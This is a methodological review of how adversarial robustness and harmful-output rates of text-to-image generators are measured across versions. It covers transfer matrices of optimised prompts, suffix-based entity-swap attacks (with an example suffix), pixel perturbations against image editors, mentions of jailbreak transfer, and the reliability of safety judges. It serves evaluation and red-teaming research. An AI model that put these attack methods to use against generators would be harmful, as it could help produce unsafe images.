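A search program finds different optimised prompts for each model, so there is no single test set. Researchers can instead optimise a set of prompts against each model and try every set on every other model. The results form a transfer matrix, where $T_{ij}$ is the share of prompts that make model $j$ fail, out of those that made model $i$ fail. Rows correspond to surrogates, the models the prompts were optimised against, and columns to targets.

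The matrix is rarely symmetrical, and the asymmetry is easy to overinterpret. In the invented example, 60% of A's failures carry over to B (180 of 300) and 72% of B's carry over to A (180 of 250). Both percentages are based on the same 180 prompts, and they differ only because B fails less often.

A high entry may also have little to do with the search. Any clutter at the end of a prompt can spoil the picture, as the random changes of wording in Du and colleagues' experiment suggest. The usual control is a set of random suffixes of the same length as the optimised ones. If $c_j$ is the rate at which model $j$ fails on those, the transfer that needs explaining is

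$$E_{ij} = T_{ij} - c_j.$$

The matrix should also include an unrelated model. If prompts made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 defeat version 1.5 and the unrelated model equally often, and both rates are well above $c_j$, the search has found something that text-to-image models in general handle badly.

The diagonal entries, which test each model on its own prompts, are 100% by construction if the researchers reuse the images from which they chose those prompts. New images give a lower, more accurate figure to compare with the other entries in the row.

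### Test sets made on a relative

Many benchmarks contain only a few rows of such a matrix, because the team develops difficult prompts on two or three open models and then tests all the other models on the prompts it keeps. For MMDT, Xu and colleagues developed the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle (whose name doesn't show that it is related to OpenAI's DALL·E).

This procedure can put models related to the surrogates at a disadvantage. If two generators are equally robust to prompts in general, but one shares a text encoder with the surrogate, that one will get the lower score. The selected prompts are exactly those that the shared encoder handles badly, and they include none that only the other generator's encoder handles badly.

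Three of the seven targets with full results are related to Stable Diffusion. XL is a later version, and Dreamlike and Openjourney are fine-tuned copies. On objects, these three lost an average of 13.3 points of accuracy, while the other four (both DALL·E versions, Flux and DeepFloyd IF) lost 6.8, which is consistent with surrogate bias. But on attributes such as colour, the relatives lost about as much as the others (35.1 points against 35.7), and on spatial relations they lost less (6.0 against 11.3), partly because their accuracy was already low. Even on objects, Dreamlike lost slightly less than DeepFloyd IF. Surrogate bias may therefore have reduced the relatives' accuracy by a few points on one task, but the published figures include no results for random suffixes, which would settle whether it did.

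The mix of prompt kinds also differs greatly between surrogates, according to rough counts worked out from the published percentages. This complicates Xu and colleagues' conclusion that prompts made on OpenDalle transfer best. DALL·E 2 gets only 36% of those prompts right, against 53% of those made on Stable Diffusion 2 and 57% of those made on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but these differences may partly reflect the kinds of prompts rather than the surrogate.

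| Surrogate | Object prompts | Attribute prompts | Spatial prompts | DALL·E 2, all prompts (%) | DALL·E 2, tasks weighted equally (%) | DALL·E 3, all prompts (%) | DALL·E 3, tasks weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 260 | 478 | 325 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| OpenDalle | 205 | 133 | 914 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 58.4 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 216 | 202 | 115 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 64.2 | 60.6 |

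Nearly three quarters of OpenDalle's prompts test spatial relations, which most generators get wrong anyway. When the three tasks are weighted equally, its advantage over 1.5 as a surrogate disappears for DALL·E 2 and reverses for DALL·E 3. OpenDalle's prompts remain the most damaging for the other five targets, but for four of them the lead over the next surrogate is less than a point. OpenDalle probably contributed so many spatial prompts because the team tried only pairs of prompts that the surrogate could draw correctly, and it drew spatial relations more accurately than the other surrogates.

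The same thing happens in the team's comparison of two search programs, GCG and MMP. GCG defeats the surrogates more often, but MMP's prompts leave every target with a lower overall accuracy, so Xu and colleagues call them more transferable. MMP's prompts lower accuracy more than GCG's on spatial relations for all seven targets, but less on objects for six of them. When the tasks are weighted equally, MMP's lead is at most about two points, and GCG leads for Dreamlike, Openjourney and DeepFloyd IF.

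Whether related models fail equally often can depend on what the attack targets. When GCG targeted objects, it succeeded at similar rates against the two surrogates, 78% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 74% for 1.5. When it targeted attributes, it succeeded in 64% of attempts against Stable Diffusion 2 but only 20% against 1.5. Testing only objects would have suggested that the two versions were about equally fragile.

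### Entity swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1

*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, by Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, reports the clearest published test of whether optimised prompts carry over between versions. They tried to replace one harmless object with another by adding five tokens to the end of a prompt, so that a prompt for a backpack in a forest would produce a cabin in a forest. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts by hand, each describing two visually distinct scenes that differ by one noun.

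Their search looks for tokens that move the text encoder's output towards the encoding of the target prompt and away from that of the original. It does not use the image backbone. They ran it ten times for each pair and generated five pictures from each result. They used a vision-language model to check the pictures, and counted an attempt as a success if most of the five matched the target caption and not the original. The model agreed with human raters 86% of the time on whether an attack had worked.

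The success rate was 21.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.4% on 2.1-base. In both versions it depended heavily on the direction of the swap. On 2.1-base the program never turned a swan on a lake into a horse, but it turned the horse into a swan in nine attempts out of ten. The team traced part of this to what the model draws when the noun is blank. A swap is easier when the target is the object the model would have drawn by default, and when the model can draw that target reliably.

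These two conditions account for the whole difference between the versions. Version 2.1 is slightly easier to attack because it is better at drawing what the attacker wants. It drew 58 of the 100 targets in at least 90% of ordinary attempts, while version 1.4 drew only 43 that reliably. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the 100 pairs into four groups, by whether the model met that 90% threshold and whether the target is closer to the default than the original object is. Applying version 1.4's attack success rates within each group to version 2.1's mix of groups gives an overall rate of 26.6%, practically the same as the 26.4% measured on 2.1.

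Versions 1.4 and 2.1-base fail about equally often, and for similar pairs of objects. But suffixes made on one version did not work on the other, and neither set worked on DALL·E 3.

The team gives no transfer rates and does not say how many suffixes it tried, so "did not work" could mean never or hardly ever. Never would be surprising, because the search often picked the target word or a related one. For example, the prompt "a red panda in a forest. chained porsche" produced a car, and "porsche" should have some influence on any encoder. The criterion for success is also strict. A suffix that removes the backpack from the picture without adding a cabin counts as a failed attack, although the model has still failed a user who wanted a backpack. Ordinary damage could therefore transfer more often than exact swaps. But a random suffix will almost never produce the attacker's chosen object,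 so any exact swaps that did carry over would have been good evidence of a shared weakness.

Shahgir and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer mainly to the encoders' training data. They reason that the two encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 in version 1.4 and OpenCLIP ViT-H in version 2.1, "have the same architecture and parameter count", which would leave the data as the obvious difference. But the published configurations show that the encoders differ in size. The text encoder of ViT-L/14 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while the text encoder of ViT-H has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. A layer of width $d$ has roughly $12d^2$ parameters, so the layers total about 85 million parameters in the first encoder and 302 million in the second. Training data may still be the main cause, but the experiment can't establish this because depth and width changed too. Testing it would require two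 encoders of the same size trained on different data, each with a backbone trained to work with it.

The omission of version 1.5 matters more. It has the same text encoder as 1.4, and the search uses only the encoder, so a search on either version would have the same target. If suffixes made on 1.4 also failed on 1.5, the backbone would have to matter more than the search method implies. If they worked, the change of encoder would be the natural explanation for their failure on 2.1.

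### Altered input pictures

Many generators can also edit a picture that the user supplies with the prompt. Researchers have tested these editors with small changes to the picture's pixels, and here they did find transfer between the same versions of Stable Diffusion. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) covers versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and the editing model InstructPix2Pix, using 100 photographs with five editing prompts for each. It reports the CLIP score, which measures how similar the edited picture is to the prompt.

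The table gives the loss in CLIP score compared with an unaltered photograph, for changes designed to disrupt the U-Net.

| Changes made against | Loss on 1.4 | Loss on 1.5 | Loss on 2.1 | Loss on InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 2.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4.81 | 4.85 | 3.55 | 1.15 |
| 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 4.05 | 0.55 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.51 | 2.80 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

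The last row is the control. Changes made against 1.4 also work on 1.5, and vice versa, and both sets keep most of their effect on 2.1. Changes made against 2.1 affect the older versions barely more than random noise does. According to the paper, 2.1 inherited the defects of version 1 and added new ones, and Stable Diffusion becomes more vulnerable as it develops.

Both parts of this conclusion are doubtful. The authors assume that each version results from further training of the one before, but Stability AI trained the U-Net of 2.0 from scratch, so 2.1 can't have inherited a defect from 1.4 or 1.5 through those weights. Similar training pictures and a similar design might have led to similar weaknesses without inheritance. Nor is 2.1 clearly the most vulnerable version. Under attacks made specifically for it, it loses 4.05 points, which is more than version 1.4 loses but less than version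 1.5 does. Its scores under attack are the lowest partly because it starts lower, at 32.0 for unaltered photographs against 34.5 and 34.7 for the other two. The choice of prompts may have contributed to that, since the authors kept those on which version 1.5 had scored best.

The same paper also reports the effect of changes designed to disrupt the image encoder, the first half of the autoencoder. These lowered version 2.1's score by 1.43 points when they were made against version 1.4, 1.38 when made against 1.5 and 1.41 when made against 2.1 itself, compared with 0.26 for random noise. The drop was nearly the same whichever version the changes were made against, as one would expect if all three versions use the same image encoder or nearly the same one.

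Later work suggests that transfer is not always one-way. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) altered photographs for a different purpose, to stop someone from fine-tuning a generator on a person's pictures and then producing new ones. They made the changes on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, fine-tuned each version on the altered photographs, and rated the results with a CLIP-based score, where higher means a worse picture. Changes made on 2.1 raised the score of 1.4 by 10.4 points, more than the 8.6 points from changes made on 1.4 itself. They raised the score of 1.5 by 5.5 points, compared with 7.8 from changes made on 1.5. In the 2023 paper, changes made on 2.1 had almost no effect on 1.4 or 1.5.

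The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. In 2023 a finished model processed the altered photograph, whereas in 2025 the model was trained on it, so the disturbance could affect the weights. The 2023 score measures whether the picture fits the prompt, while the 2025 score measures whether it looks good. Xu, Kamath and colleagues also allowed much smaller changes to each pixel (4/255, or about 0.016, against 0.1), which makes their transfer more remarkable. But their transfer results don't include a comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the damage any equally strong disturbance would have caused.

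Other recent papers mostly tested whether attacks made on older models also work on newer ones. In *DIA* (2025), pictures altered on version 1.4 consistently disrupted editing on 2.0 and 2.1, though less than on 1.4. *VOID* (2026) reports that changes made on 1.5 also work on FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, two editing models with transformer backbones. The failures differed on the Flux models, where the pictures had the wrong colours and distorted content instead of collapsing into noise.

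Altered photographs transfer from 1.4 to 2.1, while the suffixes in the entity-swap experiment don't. These results are compatible because the two attacks reach the generator through different encoders. A suffix goes through the text encoder, which Stability AI replaced between the two versions. An altered photograph goes through the image encoder, which behaves as if it had stayed the same. Transfer of altered photographs is therefore poor evidence that altered prompts will transfer, even between the same two models.

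### Shared encoders in newer generators

If optimised prompts carry over between models because the models share a text encoder, they should carry over among Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 and FLUX.1, which all use CLIP ViT-L. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only that encoder, but the others combine it with at least one more, which a suffix that confuses CLIP ViT-L may not confuse.

*Robustness in Both Domains* used a program to choose character changes based only on their effect on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion XL has two encoders, so the program looked for changes that disturbed both as much as possible on average. Changing two characters produced completely different pictures for two of the first five captions in the test collection. A change chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.5 targets only one of XL's encoders, so it would probably do less damage in XL.

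MMDT allows a rough check of this idea. XL and Flux share CLIP ViT-L with one surrogate, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but share no encoder with the other, Stable Diffusion 2. DeepFloyd IF has only a T5 encoder, so it shares none with either surrogate. If sharing an encoder matters, prompts made on 1.5 should be unusually harmful to XL and Flux. The next table compares each model's accuracy on those prompts with its accuracy on prompts made on Stable Diffusion 2. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets affects all three models, so an encoder effect should appear as lower relative accuracy for XL and Flux than for DeepFloyd IF.

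| Target | Objects (points) | Attributes (points) | Spatial relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | +4.2 | −5.3 | −2.6 |
| Flux | +5.2 | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| DeepFloyd IF | +4.1 | −4.2 | +2.6 |

The three models are almost alike on objects and attributes. The gap on spatial relations is about six prompts out of 115 for XL and four for Flux. The shared encoder made little difference, if any. Perhaps the other encoders compensated for it, or perhaps most of these suffixes do damage by cluttering the prompt, which would affect any generator. Testing a set of random suffixes would have shown whether clutter was the cause.

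A study from a neighbouring field gives stronger evidence for the encoder's role. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests assistants that share a language model but use different vision encoders. Altered images transferred well between assistants with CLIP-type encoders, and between two with encoders from another family, but poorly between the two families. Each assistant receives the image only through the encoder under attack, which makes it more similar to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with its single text encoder, than to a generator with two or three.

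The newest families could behave differently again. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image use vision-language models as text encoders, and none of these studies tried optimised prompts on either. *VOID* includes a FLUX.2 model, but only for altered pictures. Prompts that work through their meaning rather than through odd tokens should depend less on the encoder, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* that such prompts transfer strongly between different generators.

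## Judging the images and estimating the error

Wu and colleagues labelled their 40,020 pictures automatically, using the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A failure rate obtained this way depends on the checker as well as the generator. If the checker works better on one version's pictures than on another's, it can create a false difference between the versions or hide a real one.

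Let $u$ be the true share of unsafe pictures, $s$ the share of unsafe pictures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of safe pictures that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$q = s\,u + f\,(1-u).$$

If the judge catches the same share $s$ of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags the same share $f$ of safe ones for both versions, the measured difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one, so it is too small but normally has the right sign. If $s$ or $f$ differs between versions, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose that 20% of the pictures from each version are unsafe and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe pictures. If it catches 60% of the older version's unsafe pictures and 80% of the newer version's, the measured rates are 16% and 20%.

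### Checkers, vision-language models and people

The safety checker's fixed list contains 20 concepts, most of them sexual. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image classifiers, therefore scored the checker only on sexual content. If images are scored with this checker, a version that produces less nudity but just as much gore as its predecessor counts as safer.

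Vision-language models can cover more kinds of harm. LlavaGuard, which Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained on pictures labelled by human experts, gives each picture a safety rating, a category and a reason. Users can change the policy it applies. The results from such judges depend on how the instructions are worded. When Qu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4V only whether a picture was safe, its F1 score was 0.61. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed unsafe pictures and false alarms. Adding definitions of unsafe content to the prompt raised the score to between 0.68 and 0.71.

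Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, go further and give the judge a description of the risky element to look for in each picture. They report that the judge is 91.8% accurate. But they wrote these descriptions after looking at pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the judge may miss a different kind of harm in another model's pictures for the same prompt. They also generate two pictures per prompt and count the prompt as unsafe if the judge flags either one. A model with an unsafe rate of 20% per picture could score from 20% to 36% on this measure, depending on how often both pictures for a prompt are unsafe.

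Researchers usually check these programs against human judgments, but people disagree too. Qu and colleagues labelled their own collection of nearly 13,000 pictures and reached a kappa of only 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Two members of Wu's team labelled 2,250 pictures from the three versions, with 88.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.633. Dropping the pictures they disagreed on left 295 unsafe and 1,697 safe ones. The safety checker classified 80.2% of these correctly and the multi-headed safety classifier 74.3%, while calling every picture safe would have been correct for 85.2%. The team chose the safety checker because it was the more accurate of the two programs.

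According to the published figures, the safety checker flagged about 255 of the 2,250 pictures and made 394 mistakes on the 1,992 that remained. If both numbers are correct, it caught at most 78 of the 295 unsafe pictures. Its narrow list of concepts could explain this, because Wu and colleagues also count violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as unsafe. But by the same calculation, the multi-headed classifier caught at most 37, even though it covers all five categories, so one of the published figures may be wrong. Comparing versions requires the accuracy on each one, which the team doesn't report. Both classifiers flagged fewer pictures from XL than from 1.5, but the drop was 63% with the safety checker and 38% with the multi-headed classifier.

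### Sharper pictures and older judges

Qu and colleagues found that the safety checker had an F1 score of 0.833 for sexual content in pictures from the web and 0.727 for generated pictures. Two classifiers trained on photographs also did worse on generated pictures, while the multi-headed classifier, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them. These differences could be because the web and generated collections showed different things.

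The team therefore also tested pictures with the same content. They took photographs that the classifiers had flagged correctly, gave them an oil-painting style at six strengths, and arranged them in grids of smaller pictures. After removing variations whose content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. Classifiers trained on photographs generally missed more variations as the style became stronger or the grid finer. Some decline was inevitable because the team had started with photographs that the classifiers got right, but that doesn't explain why the decline grew with the strength of the style. If the same holds between versions, a generator that moves from painterly to photographic nudity will appear less safe even if it produces no more nudity than before.

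Badly formed pictures can also raise the measured rate of unsafe pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator several times on data with different shares of unsafe pictures. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 29% to 34% of the pictures from models trained only on pictures it had rated safe. By the end, it flagged about 16%. The judge may misclassify half-formed bodies as naked or injured, or the bodies may really be disturbing. In another experiment, too much further training filled the pictures with artifacts that the team says triggered the judge.

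Judges of correctness have a similar problem. GenEval, a set of 553 prompts for simple objects, colours, numbers and positions, relies on an object detector trained on COCO photographs. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people check each picture from eight generators. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 3.5 Large, the human score rose from 42.5% to 77.0%, but the automatic score rose only from 44.8% to 69.6%, missing more than a quarter of the improvement. For example, the detector had learnt that dining tables are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognise one that a newer model drew differently.

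*EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 pictures that the same detector had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 labeled 190 of them correct. The audit did not cover pictures that the detector had passed, so it can't establish the net error.

### Agreement between judges

Friedrich and colleagues had four judges label the same pictures. The table compares the model trained on data in which LlavaGuard detected no unsafe pictures with the one whose training data contained 1.2% unsafe pictures.

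| Judge | Unsafe rate, 0% condition | Unsafe rate, 1.2% condition | Difference (points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 24% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.8 | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 3.6 | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2.8 | 30% |

The absolute rates differ about twofold, but all four judges rank the two conditions in the same order and place a third condition, with 5% unsafe data, above both. This check was important because LlavaGuard had also sorted the training data and was built by some of the same researchers.

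The result is less reassuring for comparisons between successive versions, because the models in this experiment had the same design and scored about equally on image quality. There was little difference in sharpness that could have affected the judges' ratings. The judges also disagree more about generated pictures than about photographs. Of the training pictures that LlavaGuard rated safe, at least one other judge flagged 14.7% of the generated ones but only about 5% of the photographs.

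Judges may also favour particular developers' images, which matters when a company's vision-language model labels images from that company's own text-to-image model. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) combines the verdicts of three vision-language models to reduce this risk.

### Sampling error

Each rate in the table comes from 10,000 pictures. If all the pictures are independent, the standard error of the difference between LlavaGuard's two rates is

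$$\sqrt{\frac{0.166\times 0.834 + 0.206\times 0.794}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0055,$$

or 0.55 percentage points. The measured difference of 4.0 points is more than seven times as large, and its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 5.1 points. With only 1,000 pictures per model, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

Friedrich and colleagues generated one picture per prompt for this comparison. Several pictures from one prompt are not independent, because some prompts nearly always lead to an unsafe picture and others never do. If $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between pictures from the same prompt, the variance of the rate is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

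$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In another test, the team generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±1.1 points, which is the result of treating all 4,096 pictures as independent. But the published shares imply that the correlation $\rho$ is at least about 0.27, which makes the 4,096 pictures equivalent to at most about 800 independent ones. If the 256 prompts are meant to represent harmful prompts in general, the interval should be at least ±2.5 points. Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt, so with the same correlation their 13,340 pictures per version would be equivalent to fewer than 4,000 independent ones. A simple remedy is to calculate one rate per prompt and estimate the error from how much those rates vary.

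Differences between prompts can also make a comparison more precise, provided that both models receive the same prompts. Let $b$ be the share of prompts for which only the first model's picture is unsafe and $c$ the share for which only the second model's is. With one picture per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Prompts on which the models agree do not affect the difference. If both models produced unsafe images for a hypothetical 8% of the prompts, $b$ would be 8.6% and $c$ 12.6%, and the standard error would fall from 0.55 to 0.46 points. Friedrich and colleagues seem not to have paired the results by prompt. They report a p-value of 0.145 for a comparison of 20.6% with 21.5%, which is what an unpaired test gives for their counts. If the overlap were similar to the hypothetical one, a paired test would give about 0.08.

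### Variation between training runs

Estimating the sampling error is enough to judge whether one model file produces fewer unsafe images than another, but not to conclude that filtering the data caused the difference, because training the same design on the same data with another random seed also produces a different model.

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training for three conditions with a second seed, and the final rates agreed to within 0.4 points. That agreement may have been partly luck, because at the previous checkpoint, 12,500 steps earlier, the two runs of the 0% condition were 1.8 points apart.

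A larger experiment combined five training seeds with five image-generation seeds. The rates for the 0% condition ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with less than 0.7 points for the 1.2% condition. The results table probably contains a copying error, because the first row repeats the first column for both conditions. Without that row and column, the remaining four training runs of the 0% condition average 15.3%, 19.0%, 18.3% and 19.3%. These averages still have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

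With one training run per condition, the standard error of the difference is therefore about 1.9 points, not 0.55, so a gap of 4.0 points is only about twice its standard error. Averaged over the four runs, the gap is 3.8 points with a standard error of 0.9. The data still has an effect, but its size is much less certain than one would expect from 20,000 pictures. Outsiders can't estimate the variation between training runs for Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI released one finished model per version and they can't repeat the training.

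### Generation settings

The table lists the settings that a comparison of model weights should hold fixed or at least report.

| Setting | What to do |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Use the same list for every model and report the number of pictures per prompt |
| Numerical precision and batch size | Hold fixed |
| Sampler (the procedure for removing noise) and steps | Hold fixed where the models allow it |
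| Guidance | Test a common value and each developer's recommended value |
| Resolution | Use one that suits each model's training, and report it |
| Negative prompts | Leave empty or use the same one throughout |
| Prompt rewriting | Switch off, or give every model the same rewritten prompts |
| Filters | Switch off to test the weights, and report refusals separately when testing a product |

The same seed does not guarantee the same starting noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 have latents of different shapes, so their starting noise can't match. Even for one model, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports that the pictures from a given seed vary with precision and batch size. It estimates the random variation in a benchmark score based on one picture per prompt at about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for a small FLUX.2 model. Averaging four pictures per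 prompt halves that variation.

Rewriting the prompts can affect a model's score more than changing the version does. In Kamath and colleagues' human ratings, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew 77.0% of GenEval's original prompts correctly and 92.8% of the rewritten ones. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 75.2% and 85.9%. Anyone who gave rewritten prompts only to 3 Medium would wrongly conclude that it was much better than 3.5 Large.

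Filters can make a comparison meaningless. If the Stable Diffusion safety checker is left on during generation and is also used to judge the images, it has already removed every image it would count as unsafe, so the measured unsafe rate is zero for any model.

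## Comparing successive open-weight versions

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's filters, so outsiders can test what each version's weights produce. Two studies that did this with harmful requests seem to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion became safer with each of the three versions they tested, but Friedrich and colleagues found that open-weight models as a group became less safe between October 2022 and early 2026.

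### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL

Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt and calculated the share that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged. Averaged across prompts, this share was 20.9% for version 1.5, 14.4% for 2.1 and 11.3% for XL. The rate fell by almost half in the nine months between the first release and the last, and two thirds of the fall came between 1.5 and 2.1.

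The team probably gave each of its five prompt collections equal weight in these averages, as it did for a fourth model, Stable Cascade, which Stability AI released in February 2024. Stable Cascade's published average of 11.7% is the plain mean of the five collection scores; weighting them by their number of prompts would give 10.3%. With equal weights, the 30 template prompts count for as much as the 500 from 4chan, so the averages are less certain than one would expect from 13,340 pictures per version. On the pessimistic assumptions that every prompt yields either ten unsafe pictures or none and that the versions' results are unrelated, the fall from 1.5 to 2.1 is nearly three times its standard error, but the fall from 2.1 to XL is only about one and a half times. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would probably make both estimates more certain.

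The choice of prompts also put version 1.5 at a disadvantage. The team took 400 of the 1,334 prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB, choosing only those whose stored picture had already been flagged as unsafe. Those pictures came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the prompts had already produced unsafe pictures from a close relative of 1.5. A later version that was just as unsafe overall, but failed on different prompts, would have looked safer. This can't explain the whole decline, because the rate also fell on the 4chan prompts, which the team did not select in this way.

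Most of the prompts were sexual, and most of the improvement was in sexual content. Two authors inspected the images for prompts on which the later versions scored better, and saw nudity and sexual acts gradually disappear. They also inspected the images for the 30 template prompts, the only collection that covers all five of their categories (sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political). In the four non-sexual categories, they saw similar levels of unsafe content in all three versions. For example, every version produced a mutilated body when the prompt described one, and the images differed only in style and quality.

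The team suggests this may be because LAION had labelled only pornographic and sexualised pictures in its collection, so developers had no ready-made labels for filtering out gore or hate. The observation itself is based on two people's impressions of the pictures from a few dozen prompts, and the paper gives no counts. The safety checker could not have provided these counts because its list of concepts is mostly sexual.

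Version 2.1 still produced nudity. Openly sexual words triggered it less often than in 1.5, but the name of an artist known for nudes could be enough. Some users had tried to prevent this by asking for clothes. In Wu and colleagues' example of such a prompt, 1.5 added no clothes, 2.1 added clothes that left the body exposed, and XL produced a clothed figure. The researchers hypothesise that the two older versions had learnt to associate certain artists with naked women rather than with a painting style.

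The team chose these examples from prompts for which at least half of 1.5's pictures were unsafe and fewer than half of XL's were, so they can't show how often XL does better, but they help show what it does instead. The team checked whether XL's safe pictures still matched the request, using 21 prompts with openly sexual words and 29 with indirect ones, mostly artists' names. All 29 indirect prompts led to plausible matches, but only two of the 21 explicit ones did. XL therefore seems to be safer for two reasons, which the unsafe rate doesn't distinguish. It captures artists' styles better, and it often fails to draw, or avoids drawing, what an explicit prompt asks for.

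Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement in 2.1 to filtered training data. That is plausible for sexual content, but Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder and trained a new backbone. For XL, Wu and colleagues say they are speculating when they suggest that Stability AI may have filtered the data, added pictures in various artistic styles, or suppressed sexual content during generation.

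The decline seems to have stopped with XL. Stable Cascade's rate of 11.7% is about the same as XL's 11.3%. Wu and colleagues infer that Stability AI may have taken similar precautions with both, but similar rates are weak evidence of similar causes. Stable Cascade's rate was lowest on the 4chan prompts (6.2%) and highest on those from I2P (21.6%), so it too may handle explicit words better than artistic allusions. However, only the I2P prompts had already produced a flagged picture, which could also explain their higher rate.

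### Seventeen models from 2022 to 2026

Friedrich and colleagues gave 10,000 prompts to 17 open-weight models and had LlavaGuard judge the pictures. Of the prompts, 1,000 are harmless and the rest are split evenly among nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. A straight line fitted to the results rises by about six percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the whole period. This is about twice the largest effect the team produced in its own training experiments by adding unsafe pictures to the data.

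The models do not follow the line closely. The Spearman correlation between release date and unsafe rate, which compares how the models rank on each, is 0.58. It would be 1 if every newer model were less safe than all the older ones. A value of 0.58 means, roughly, that the newer of two randomly chosen models will be less safe about 70% of the time, so release date alone is a poor guide to which of two models is safer.

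Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed relatively stable. The caption of the team's graph mentions a logarithmic scale, so "most steeply" may refer to proportional growth. Both categories can start from very low levels. In a model that the team trained on data without detected unsafe pictures, they together accounted for only 0.8% of all pictures. If the earliest of the 17 models started at a similar level, even a fivefold increase in both would add only about three points, and most of the 20-point rise must have come from other categories.

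The paper's text and supplement do not list the unsafe rate of each of the 17 models, although the team sent each provider the results for its own models before publication. The trend applies to the models as a group, so readers cannot use it to compare, say, one version of Stable Diffusion with the next.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

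| | Wu and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three versions from one developer | 17 open-weight models |
| Release dates | October 2022 to July 2023 | October 2022 to early 2026 |
| Prompts | 1,334, mostly sexual | 10,000, of which 9,000 are divided equally among nine kinds of harm |
| Pictures per model | 13,340 | 10,000 |
| Judge | Stable Diffusion safety checker | LlavaGuard |
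| Sexual content | Fell | Nudity relatively stable |
| Other harm | Similar levels, judged by eye | Hate and self-harm rose most steeply |

The most obvious explanation is that the studies tested for different kinds of harm. Sexual content and nudity are only two of Friedrich's nine categories, so a version that improved only on these would gain much less in that test than in Wu's. For example, if a new version's unsafe rate fell from 30% to 15% on sexual prompts and stayed at 15% on all others, its overall rate would fall from 28.5% to 15% in a test where nine in ten harmful prompts were sexual, but only from 18.3% to 15% where two in nine were.

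The rate still declines with the second mix, but by much less. If the pattern that Wu and colleagues saw had continued in later models, with less sexual content and no change elsewhere, Friedrich and colleagues would have found a slight improvement. The last two rows of the table also show that, within each kind of harm, the trend is less favourable across the 17 models than across the three versions of Stable Diffusion. The mix of prompts explains part of the disagreement, but something else must have pushed the rate up.

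The choice of judge could contribute to this. LlavaGuard looks for all nine kinds of harm, while the safety checker largely misses self-harm and hate. The two did rank the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained themselves in the same order, but those models differed mainly in how much sexual content they produced, which the safety checker can detect. Sexual content and nudity account for about two thirds of the increase in unsafe images between the model trained on 0% unsafe pictures and the one trained on 1.2%. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the safety checker would also register a rise in self-harm. For the 17 models, the paper reports only LlavaGuard's verdicts.

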